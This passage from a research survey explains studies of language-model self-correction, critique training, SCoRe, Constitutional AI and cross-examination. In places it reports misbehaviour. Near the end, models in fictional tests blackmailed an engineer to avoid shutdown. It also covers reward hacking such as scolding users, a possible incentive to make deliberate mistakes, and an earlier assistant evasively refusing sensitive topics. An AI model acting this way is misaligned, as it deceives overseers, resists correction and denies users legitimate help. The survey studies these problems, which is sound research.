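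Unaided review lowered every score. GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions per test, so each question is worth half a point, but GPT-4 still got 13 fewer right on GSM8K after review. The team also tried three wordings of the review prompt on Llama 2 and on GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. None raised a score, though with the mildest wording GPT-4-Turbo got only one fewer question right on GSM8K.

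The earlier studies obtained their gains by using the answer key, so the model never revised a right answer and got another try at every wrong one. This raises accuracy even if the model doesn't review its answers. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds, close to the 89.7% in the table.

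Without a key, the result depends on two rates. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of questions correctly, repairs a fraction $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $b$ of its right ones, its accuracy after review is

$$p+(1-p)f-pb$$

GPT-4 scored 95.5% on GSM8K, so correcting half its errors would add 2.25 points, but changing 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain. The more accurate a model is, the lower its false alarm rate must be for review to help. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, but its changes more often spoiled a right answer than corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options are plausible, and a request for review may itself push the model towards another option.

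"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" gives two further reasons why self-correction had looked better than it was. First, self-correction uses several responses per question, so it should be compared with methods that use the same number. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses per question, but a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Second, some studies had started with a poor prompt. In a writing test with fixed requirements, self-correction had raised the score from 44% to 67%, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the model scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

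These results are for models from 2023, and not everyone accepted the general conclusion. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) asserts the opposite in its title. Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, write that o1 renewed the hope that models can correct their own reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, which Yang and colleagues used for training, also contain frequent checks and changes of approach. But a model that corrects itself while working out an answer may still do badly when asked to review a finished one. It has already fixed the errors it could easily find, and when most of its answers are right, even a few false alarms could outweigh the corrections. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) still describes a "self-correction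 blind spot" in language models. It remains an open question how the reasoning models of 2026 would do on Huang and colleagues' test, without an answer key.

### Why finding an error can be easier than avoiding it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model may be able to correct an answer it first got wrong because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

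The multiplication from the beginning illustrates this. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder after division by 9. The remainders of 17 and 24 are 8 and 6, and their product, 48, leaves 3, so the right answer must also leave 3. But 398 leaves 2, so it is wrong. The check takes a few seconds and doesn't reveal the right answer, 408. It can also miss errors, such as 417, which would pass because it is off by exactly 9.

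Saunders and colleagues used a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which a solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. With nine variables, the solver may have to search through many of the 512 possible settings, while a critic needs to find only one condition that fails. The critic also sees the complete solution, whereas the model that wrote it had to choose each token before it knew what would follow.

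The advantage is smaller on other tasks. In an addition task from the same study, the critic had to name a wrong digit and supply the right one, which is hardly easier than doing that part of the sum. For some questions, checking an answer is no simpler than producing one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where evaluating the plan may raise economic questions as hard as the original one.

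### Measuring what a model can recognise and explain

A model might produce a bad summary and recognise that it is bad, but be unable to say why. Saunders and colleagues measured these abilities separately. They trained models of five sizes to answer questions about short texts, estimate whether an answer had a flaw, write critiques and revise answers. The training examples came from people, who wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries. Each model learned all the tasks together so that its critiques could draw on the same knowledge as its answers.

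To put the abilities on one scale, the team compared the quality of the answers that each could select:

- **Generation:** the average quality of one sampled answer.
- **Discrimination:** the quality of the better of two answers, when the model picks the one it considers less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critique:** the quality of the better of two answers, when the model criticises both and people pick the one with the less serious valid criticism.

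Discrimination and critique both outperformed generation, except on tasks that a model could not do at all, so the models could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, whose models had no special training in judging answers and had to decide whether to change a single answer rather than choose the better of two.

Models were also better at discrimination than critique on the summaries and on 3-SAT, and on the summaries the gap stayed about the same as models grew. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. But they mention that, on the summaries, a model might instead recognise a careless contributor's writing style and mark the answer down without noticing any particular flaw.

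Critique beat discrimination on addition and on RACE, a reading test, but the method favours critique on these tasks. A program checked each criticism against the truth, so the model could guess at flaws and a wrong guess did no harm, but nothing checked the model's own estimate of whether an answer was flawed.

The model's critiques helped people find flaws that contributors had planted in summaries. Other readers found the flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries, but these revisions were better than revisions made without a critique only when the model first picked the most promising of several critiques. The smallest models gained little or nothing from revising, with or without a critique.

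### Training on critiques in place of solutions

Wang and colleagues trained models to write critiques and then tested them on solving problems. They took 50,000 question-answer pairs from WebInstruct, a collection from educational websites that contains many mistakes, and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. The models learned to produce the critique from the question and answer, as in Song and colleagues' feedback modelling, but here it was the only training task. The models received no reward, and the answers they learned to criticise were not their own.

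The table compares this with ordinary imitation of solutions. It shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in percent, when the models answered directly.

| Text that the model learned to write | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Unchecked answers from the collection | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o had approved | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
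| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques thus improved the first attempts of all three models, and it worked better than training on solutions. The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers is the most informative, because the questions and the teacher were the same. Shorter critiques still brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 55.2%, so length does not explain the difference. Critiques by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, brought it to 52.0%, slightly more than GPT-4o's own answers did.

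The size of the advantage is less certain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, critique training led training on GPT-4o's answers by 6.7 points, but about two fifths of that lead came from Minerva-Math, one of the six tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also the model whose scores rose under random rewards. The lead over the best imitation method was 3.5 points on DeepSeek-Math-7B, which is from a different model family.

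Correct answers entered this training in two ways. First, GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers to be right, and in most of these cases the model being trained presumably saw a correct solution. Second, GPT-4o could correct the remaining answers, because its prompt asked only for a brief explanation and a verdict. In a published example, a student claims that mitosis, ordinary cell division, produces eggs and sperm, and GPT-4o replies that meiosis does. Wang and colleagues do not report how many critiques contain the correct solution. They checked 50 critiques for accuracy and found mistakes in about 20%. In one, GPT-4o went through a student's solution of a quadratic equation line by line and approved the wrong roots.

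The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to solve problems from text that discusses solutions, but not that the criticism alone was enough. Testing that would require removing the confirmations and corrections from the critiques and measuring how much of the gain remained.

Learning to imitate GPT-4o's critiques did not make the model reliable at judging its own work. Wang and colleagues had the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B criticise its solution and try again if it found an error, up to eight times. With the same low sampling randomness, it solved 77.9% of the MATH problems this way and 78.8% when it answered without self-critique. With more randomness, self-critique still scored lower on MATH but half a point higher on Minerva-Math.

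The model made both kinds of misjudgement on a question about pairing four bowls with four glasses, where both sets came in the same four colours. It once answered that only one pairing was possible and approved this answer, although the question gave a blue bowl with a yellow glass as an example. Another time it correctly answered 16 but rejected its answer.

### Rewarding a critic through another model's revision

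A critic can learn from the effect of its own critiques instead of copying a stronger model's. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) use two models that start from the same base model. The actor solves a problem, the critic comments on the solution, and the actor revises it. The actor is first trained to solve problems and follow critiques, then stays fixed while the critic learns.

The obvious reward for the critic is 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong, according to an answer key. In a first experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, this made the critic too cautious. It protected right answers but did not get much better at helping the actor repair wrong ones. Rewarding the improvement over the first attempt had the same effect. This makes sense because the critique cannot change the first attempt, so subtracting that attempt's reward does not change how the critiques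 rank. A third reward gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a right one. This made the critic too aggressive, so the actor repaired more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones.

A small calculation shows how the reward can shift the critic's verdicts without making them more accurate. Suppose the critic believes that an attempt is right with probability $q$. If it approves, the answer stays. If it objects, the actor repairs a wrong answer with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. Under the first reward, objecting pays if

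$$(1-q)f>qb$$

With $f=0.2$ and $b=0.3$, the critic should object when $q$ is below 0.40. Under the third reward, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only a fifth as large, and the threshold rises to 0.77. A critic that assigns an answer a 60% chance of being right should therefore object to it under the third reward but approve it under the other, on the same evidence.

In many cases, the reward is also the same whether the critic's verdict is right or wrong. With $f=0.2$, the actor fails to repair four out of five wrong answers even after a justified objection, and the critic then gets zero, as if it had approved the mistake. Similarly, the critic loses nothing for an unjustified objection when the actor keeps its right answer. The reward can still teach the critic which hints this actor can use, so the critic can become more helpful while remaining poor at telling right answers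 from wrong ones. Xi and colleagues observed that under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong attempts and worse at judging the other kind.

Their solution is to train the verdict first. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer agrees with the key and 0 otherwise. The second stage adds the reward for a right revision:

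$$r=r_{\text{refine}}+0.2\,r_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 when the revision is correct, and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 when the verdict is correct. Another term keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. The table shows results on MATH, in percent. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward the critic based only on the revision.

| Critic | 3B model, after revision | 3B model, verdicts right | 7B model, after revision | 7B model, verdicts right |
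|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 36.9 | – | 45.7 | – |
| Fine-tuned on sample critiques | 44.2 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| Retroformer | 44.5 | 65.1 | 52.3 | 68.0 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 85.2 |

The 3B actor's first attempts were wrong 63.1% of the time, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been 63.1% accurate. Retroformer's critic scored only two points higher, and its verdicts were slightly less accurate than before reinforcement learning. Critique-RL's verdicts were far more accurate, but its revised answers beat CTRL's by only 2.5 points for the 3B model and 4.5 for the 7B.

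The critic's verdicts had improved, but they still limited accuracy. When an answer key replaced them during the test, so that the critic only had to give useful feedback, accuracy after revision rose by another 4.7 points for both models. On AQuA, a multiple-choice test of algebra problems, it rose by 8.7 points for the 3B model and 12.6 for the 7B.

The actor never changed, so its first attempts did not improve. All the gains come from a second attempt made with the critic's help, and a user would have to run the critic each time to get them. Improving the first attempts would require another step, such as self-distillation.

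Both stages of the critic's training relied on the answer key, though the trained critic works without it. The second stage rewards a critique that gives the answer away at least as much as one that only locates the error. The critic did not learn from a stronger model's critiques, but it may have learned to solve some of the problems itself and pass on the results. It also helped on problems outside its training data, raising the 3B actor's score from 70.7% to 78.3% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, but only from 15.1% to 16.8% on the much harder TheoremQA.

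### Two attempts by the same model

A single model could in principle be both actor and critic. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer a problem twice. Before the second attempt, the model is told that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct the error if there is one. The prompt is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. The model writes no separate critique, so any criticism has to happen within the second solution.

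In one example, the model has to find a remainder after division by 7. It correctly reduces the problem to finding the remainder of 192 but gets 1. On the second attempt, it simplifies the product before multiplying it out and correctly gets 3.

The table shows results on 500 MATH problems. The last two columns give the share of all problems on which the second attempt changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the share on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

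| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitation of the model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, with examples of right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitation of wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, with examples of right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
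| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The first row shows the same result that Huang and colleagues found, on another model. Imitating only successful corrections made the results worse, because these examples always start from a wrong answer and so never show when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples of right answers made the model too reluctant to correct itself. In the fifth row, the second attempt changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

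Another weakness of imitation was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, while training changed which mistakes the model made. As Kumar and colleagues trained a model on paired answers, it got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch by always having the model practise on its latest attempts. But when the team rewarded correct second attempts, both attempts improved and the difference between them did not grow, because the model had mostly stopped changing its answer.

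This is probably because revising makes the untrained model less accurate. Its second attempts are right 41.4% of the time, but would be right 52.6% of the time if it simply repeated its first answers. The quickest way to a higher reward is therefore to stop revising. Once the model rarely changes an answer, there are few successful corrections for training to reinforce. Because the same weights produce both attempts, the model can keep raising its reward by improving its first answer and repeating it. On problems it has learned to solve, this earns as much reward as real self-correction would, so the difference appears only on new problems, where first attempts still fail.

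SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, works against this in two stages. The first stage rewards right second attempts and penalises any change in how the model writes first attempts. Since the model cannot improve its first answer, it has to earn the reward by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the second attempt earns

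$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha=2$, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, leaving a right answer right earns 1, failing twice earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 2. Copying still pays when the first answer is right, but it earns nothing when the first answer is wrong.

Such a bonus could lead to reward hacking. If $\alpha$ is 2 and the first attempt's own reward is added, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. If the first attempt were credited with this total, the model could earn more reward by making a mistake on purpose. First attempts on MATH improved from 52.6% to 60.0%, so there is no sign that this happened there.

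SCoRe raised accuracy on the second attempt by 23 points, mainly by teaching the model when to leave an answer alone. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones contributed 14.4 points, and better first attempts contributed 7.4. Correcting more errors contributed only 1.2 points, although the model did fix a larger share of its wrong first answers, 14.5% compared with about 10% before. Out of 500 problems, the trained model corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 right ones wrong.

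SCoRe's better first attempts do not show a benefit from practising correction either. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model for single answers only, its first attempts reached 61.8% accuracy, slightly more than with SCoRe, and its second attempts fell to 59.4%. SCoRe's second attempts were 2.6 points more accurate than this model's first attempts.

The second attempt is worthwhile if it improves accuracy more than other uses of the same computation. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts improved accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half as first attempts and the other half to correct them improved it by 10.5 points.

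In programming, the team trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, accuracy on second attempts rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, while accuracy on first attempts fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164. The reward for both attempts depended on correctness, which was checked against an answer key in mathematics and with test cases in programming. The model had neither during evaluation, so it had to judge for itself whether its first attempt needed correcting.

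## Constitutional AI: critique and revision against written principles

Kumar and colleagues could reward a correct second attempt because they had an answer key. There is no answer key for whether a reply to a would-be burglar is acceptable, so developers usually pay people to judge replies, often tens of thousands of them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human judgements about harm with a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution. Their model criticises its own replies against the principles, rewrites those replies and is trained on the rewritten versions.

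The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained to be harmless this way, often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because the people comparing its replies had preferred evasive ones. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why.

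### One request in the first stage

Constitutional AI starts with an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so the assistant usually complies with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (the researchers made up the advice).

The model then receives a critique request to identify ways in which its reply was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. It then receives a revision request to rewrite the reply without any such content. In the new reply, it strongly advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.

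Each principle pairs a critique request with a revision request. The team wrote 16 principles for this stage. Many overlap, while others address specific concerns such as gender bias, criminal activity or suitability for young children. The model's response to each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, with a principle drawn at random each time.

Bai and colleagues dropped the first reply and the critique and paired each revision directly with the user's request. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the pairs from all four rounds of revision, mixed with the helpful assistant's ordinary replies to harmless requests. This is self-distillation, as in Song and colleagues' experiments, but without a checker to score each revision, so the model trained on good and bad revisions alike.

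### The same request in the second stage

The fine-tuned model now answers the wifi request twice. Suppose answer A is a bare refusal, while answer B explains the objection and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. Another language model, the feedback model, reads the conversation, both answers and one of 16 further principles, such as an instruction to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Without writing a critique, the feedback model assigns probabilities to "(A)" and "(B)", which the team rescales to add up to one.

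If B gets 0.8, that number becomes the label for the pair. A preference model then learns to give each answer a score $s$. With the usual loss for such models, a pair with label $p$ for B contributes

$$-p\log\sigma(s_B-s_A)-(1-p)\log\sigma(s_A-s_B)$$

which is smallest when $s_B-s_A=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.8 therefore asks for a gap of 1.39, while a label of 1 would push the gap up without limit. Labels based on probabilities worked much better than labels of 0 and 1 in the experiments. Reinforcement learning then trains the first-stage model to raise its score. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it differs from RLHF only in where the comparisons come from.

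In a variant, the helpful assistant acted as the feedback model and reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually settled on one option while reasoning, so the probabilities it gave were close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results. Without a limit, the trained model's replies became more extreme.

Too much training against the preference model also led to reward hacking. Some models scolded users or added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to harmful prompts.

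### Which human judgements remained

No person labelled a reply as harmful or harmless for this training. People still supplied much of the rest.

| Ingredient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of answers for harmlessness | 182,831 | Feedback model |
| Comparisons of answers for helpfulness | 135,296 | People |
| Harmful requests for the first stage | 42,496 and 140,335 | People and a language model, respectively |
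| Revisions used as target answers | 4 per harmful request | Helpful assistant |
| Principles | 16 per stage | Researchers |

Constitutional AI used human feedback on helpfulness twice, first to train the assistant that could follow an instruction to criticise itself, and later to help train the final preference model. Nobody wrote an example reply to the wifi request, but the first stage still trains the model to imitate target answers, which the model produced with the help of a principle.

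Human judgement about harm also entered through the principles, which Bai and colleagues chose in an ad hoc, iterative way. When models became too harsh, the team rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and behaviour seemed to improve. A researcher who edits a principle after reading replies is giving feedback on harmlessness, though in a few sentences instead of thousands of labels.

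### Harmlessness, helpfulness and a changed instruction

To compare the models, crowdworkers talked with two at a time and chose the better reply at each step. The team converted 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness into Elo scores, ratings borrowed from chess in which the gap between two models reflects how often people prefer one to the other.

At 52 billion parameters, the size of the main models, the helpful-only RLHF model was the most harmful. The model from the first stage alone was less harmful, an RLHF model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness was less harmful still, and the models from the second stage were the least harmful. The first-stage model was less helpful than either RLHF model. After the second stage, the constitutional models were less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. Having the feedback model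 reason step by step made them slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The lead over human labels is hard to interpret because the instructions to workers had changed. The human harmlessness labels dated from an earlier period, when workers simply chose the more harmless reply. In these tests, workers were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The RLHF model was therefore rated lower for evasiveness it had learned from the older labels, while the researchers could write the new preference into their principles. New human labels might have closed the gap. The result does show one practical advantage of principles, since a team can change a sentence faster than it can collect new labels.

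A model trained on crowdworkers' ratings also scored the harmfulness of replies to 64 harmful prompts from 0 to 4. By this measure, the helpful-only assistant became more harmful during training, while the constitutional models and the RLHF model trained on both kinds of labels became less harmful.

### Whether the written critique is needed

The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later ones changed less, although a preference model trained on human labels scored each successive revision higher on harmlessness and lower on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues warn that high scores are less reliable. The scores may also have rewarded evasiveness if this preference model was trained on the same older labels.

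In a published example, a reply about stealing from a grocery store without getting caught goes through four rounds of critique and revision. The first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. The second states that stealing is illegal. The third critique is that the reply should point this out, although it already does. The fourth critique, apparently based on the principle about young children, is that the talk of illegality is too intense, and the last revision removes it. What counted as a flaw therefore depended partly on which principle was selected. Using more principles did not noticeably change the harmlessness scores, though the team expected it to make the replies more varied.

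Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by requesting a revision without one and scoring the results with the same preference model. Critiques generally made revisions more harmless in smaller models but made little difference in larger ones, although revisions with a critique always scored slightly higher. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions still improved on the first replies. The team kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect and help uncover subtler harms.

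Most of the large models' improvement therefore came from something other than the critique, most likely the revision request, which already lists what to remove. Direct revision still uses a general criticism that a researcher wrote in advance, and a large model can apply it without first stating the specific fault. Smaller models seem to benefit from stating the fault first. The test compared only the revisions, so it doesn't show how models trained on direct revisions would have performed.

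### Why the result does not carry over to reasoning

Huang and colleagues found that self-review made answers to mathematics problems worse, but in Constitutional AI, replies improved even when the critiques were inaccurate. One reason is that a principle specifies what to look for, and the model has usually learned enough to find it. The wifi reply is at fault because it helps someone break the law, and a model can learn from ordinary text that hacking a neighbour's network is illegal. But an instruction to find arithmetic errors doesn't help a model that calculates 17 × 4 as 58.

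Revising a harmful reply is also easier than correcting a sum, because declining and explaining why is an acceptable reply to almost any harmful request, whereas the corrected sum must contain 408. An overstated critique of a harmful reply may make the revision more cautious than necessary, but an unjustified objection to a correct sum can lead the model to replace it with a wrong one.

The effect of a review also depends on how many of the first replies are acceptable. Suppose a review repairs 80% of bad answers and spoils 10% of good ones. If only 20% of the first replies are acceptable, as might happen with requests designed to provoke harm, the review raises the share to 82%. The same review would lower the share for a model that is already right almost every time, as GPT-4 was on GSM8K. Bai and colleagues critiqued replies to harmful requests but not replies to harmless ones.

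The contrast is a matter of degree. Judging whether a chemical procedure is dangerous can take as much expertise as carrying it out, and written principles don't supply that expertise. Principles can also be too vague to settle a case. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which models from several companies judge the same conversations. When they disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to an ambiguous passage in the constitution and drafts a correction for a person to approve. The judges must come from different companies because models from one family share biases, so agreement among them doesn't show that the wording is clear. Clearer instructions can't settle a disagreement in mathematics, because there the judges disagree about a fact.

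### Smaller open models

Few people outside large companies can train a 52-billion-parameter model, so later researchers tried the method on smaller ones. In *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), Xue Zhang ran both stages on Meta's Llama 3-8B, using 10,000 revised replies for the first stage and 5,000 comparisons for the second. GPT-4o made the comparisons, and Zhang used DPO in place of the preference model and reinforcement learning.

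The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the average score dropped from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. The model had also started to end some replies by repeating the same farewell. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. With no checker to catch such faults, the model learned to imitate them.

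Zhang tested only one model size, so the experiment cannot establish the conclusion that self-improvement appears only in larger models. Filtering out the emojis might have prevented the repetition. The lower MT-Bench score may have a separate cause, since Zhang fine-tuned only on the revisions, while Bai and colleagues mixed in ordinary helpful replies. Srivastava and Aggarwal also put a size threshold at about 50 billion parameters, below which revision often makes replies less coherent even when they satisfy the constitution.

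Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, found that self-critique and revision reduced harm much more in some models than in others of similar size. They took four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and suppressed their tendency to refuse by removing one direction from their internal activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and revised them, without training. The answers of the two Llama-based models became much less harmful, especially those of the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose revisions contained no harmful content in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

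Removing the refusals may have caused some of the difference. Afterwards, Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgements fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, near chance, because it almost always said that nothing was wrong. Yet it still scored 82.1% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, down from 89.8%. So it was much better at recognising harm among given options than at pointing it out unprompted, similar to the gap between discrimination and critique that Saunders and colleagues measured. If this holds more widely, a small model may be better at judging in the second stage, where it picks between two answers, than at critiquing in the first.

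### Principles in current training

*Constitutional AI* presented its principles as temporary ones for research and recommended that a wider group develop better ones. Others have since written their own. The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes keeping basic commitments, such as human rights, relatively fixed while the public helps revise the more practical rules.

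Anthropic has moved away from short standalone principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains the values and judgement Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes cases. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the document at more than 35,000 tokens. Askell and colleagues give reasons because, they argue, training on a narrow rule can affect a model's whole character. A model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the user, may come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. The 2022 models had a similar habit, and one answered a racist question by encouraging the user to seek therapy, among other things.

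Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, states that the company uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write training material, including replies that fit the constitution's values, which correspond to the target answers in Constitutional AI's first stage, and rankings of possible replies, which correspond to the comparisons in the second. The announcement doesn't mention critique and revision, so it's unclear whether Claude still criticises its drafts.

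Claude also learns from text about the constitution, a different use of principles. Willison reports that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its prompt, and that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used the document in training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this approach by training models on synthetic documents that discuss a set of principles, before fine-tuning them on behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents had discussed.

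In earlier tests, models facing a fictional dilemma sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, another account of the work, reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough and that teaching Claude to explain its choices worked better. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an unsigned secondary summary, training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to the same responses lowered it to 3%. As with Wang and colleagues' critiques, the model learned more from text discussing an answer than from the answer alone. But the gain here came from showing the model good conduct and explaining it, without criticising the model's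 own mistakes.

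## Cross-examination and contradictions as a training signal

A constitution gives a critic a standard for judging a reply. A factual claim may have no relevant principle or answer key to check it against, but a critic can still look for contradictions between the claim and the same model's other statements.

### Questioning a model about its own claim

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses cross-examination to detect errors. The idea comes from the courtroom, and some debate training also uses it as a rule. One language model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, asks questions about it. The same model can play both roles under different prompts.

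In the paper's example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera has any connection with marriage, and whether other gods do. The examinee now names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner asks one follow-up question about Hymenaeus, then rules the claim incorrect.

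The decisive question repeated the original one, and the examinee answered it differently the second time. The contradiction alone doesn't show which answer is correct. The examiner accepted the second, perhaps because the other replies supported it, or perhaps because of its prior knowledge of the myth. Its verdict may therefore depend on more than the contradiction.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions. The table gives results with GPT-3 in both roles. Each cell lists precision, the percentage of rejected claims that were wrong, followed by recall, the percentage of wrong claims that the method rejected.

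| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Are you sure?" | 74.8 / 17.9 | 80.3 / 19.8 | 74.9 / 20.7 | 74.6 / 22.7 |
| Let the model answer "I don't know" | 43.0 / 42.1 | 47.9 / 45.7 | 60.9 / 45.3 | 52.1 / 37.6 |
| The same, with examples | 71.5 / 46.3 | 70.6 / 49.7 | 70.0 / 57.6 | 76.9 / 37.7 |
| Reject answers of low probability | 38.6 / 85.8 | 39.6 / 84.4 | 56.2 / 72.7 | 60.8 / 69.7 |
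| One cross-examination | 78.8 / 69.9 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 70.5 / 66.6 | 75.5 / 69.1 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 80.7 / 77.9 | 83.1 / 72.1 | 79.3 / 76.8 | 82.2 / 71.4 |

GPT-3's claims on LAMA were wrong 20.2% of the time. Out of 1,000 such claims, a majority vote over three cross-examinations would catch about 157 of the 202 wrong ones and also reject 38 correct ones. Asking "Are you sure?" would catch only 36 of the wrong ones.

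The follow-up questions may contribute less than the team suggests. It found that a version without them did much worse than a majority vote over three examinations with them. But a single examination with follow-ups was hardly better than the version without them, except on PopQA. If the version without follow-ups was also run only once, most of the drop comes from not having the majority vote.

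Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered some of the questions wrongly. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked how many it has, the examinee said eight again and added that three edges meet at each corner. Both statements are true of a cube, so they don't contradict each other.

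Better questions might find more conflicts. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) generates yes-or-no questions from a model's explanation of its answer. The program breaks the original question and the explanation into subject-predicate-object triples, then turns connected triples into new questions. It also works out which reply to each would be consistent with what the model has already written.

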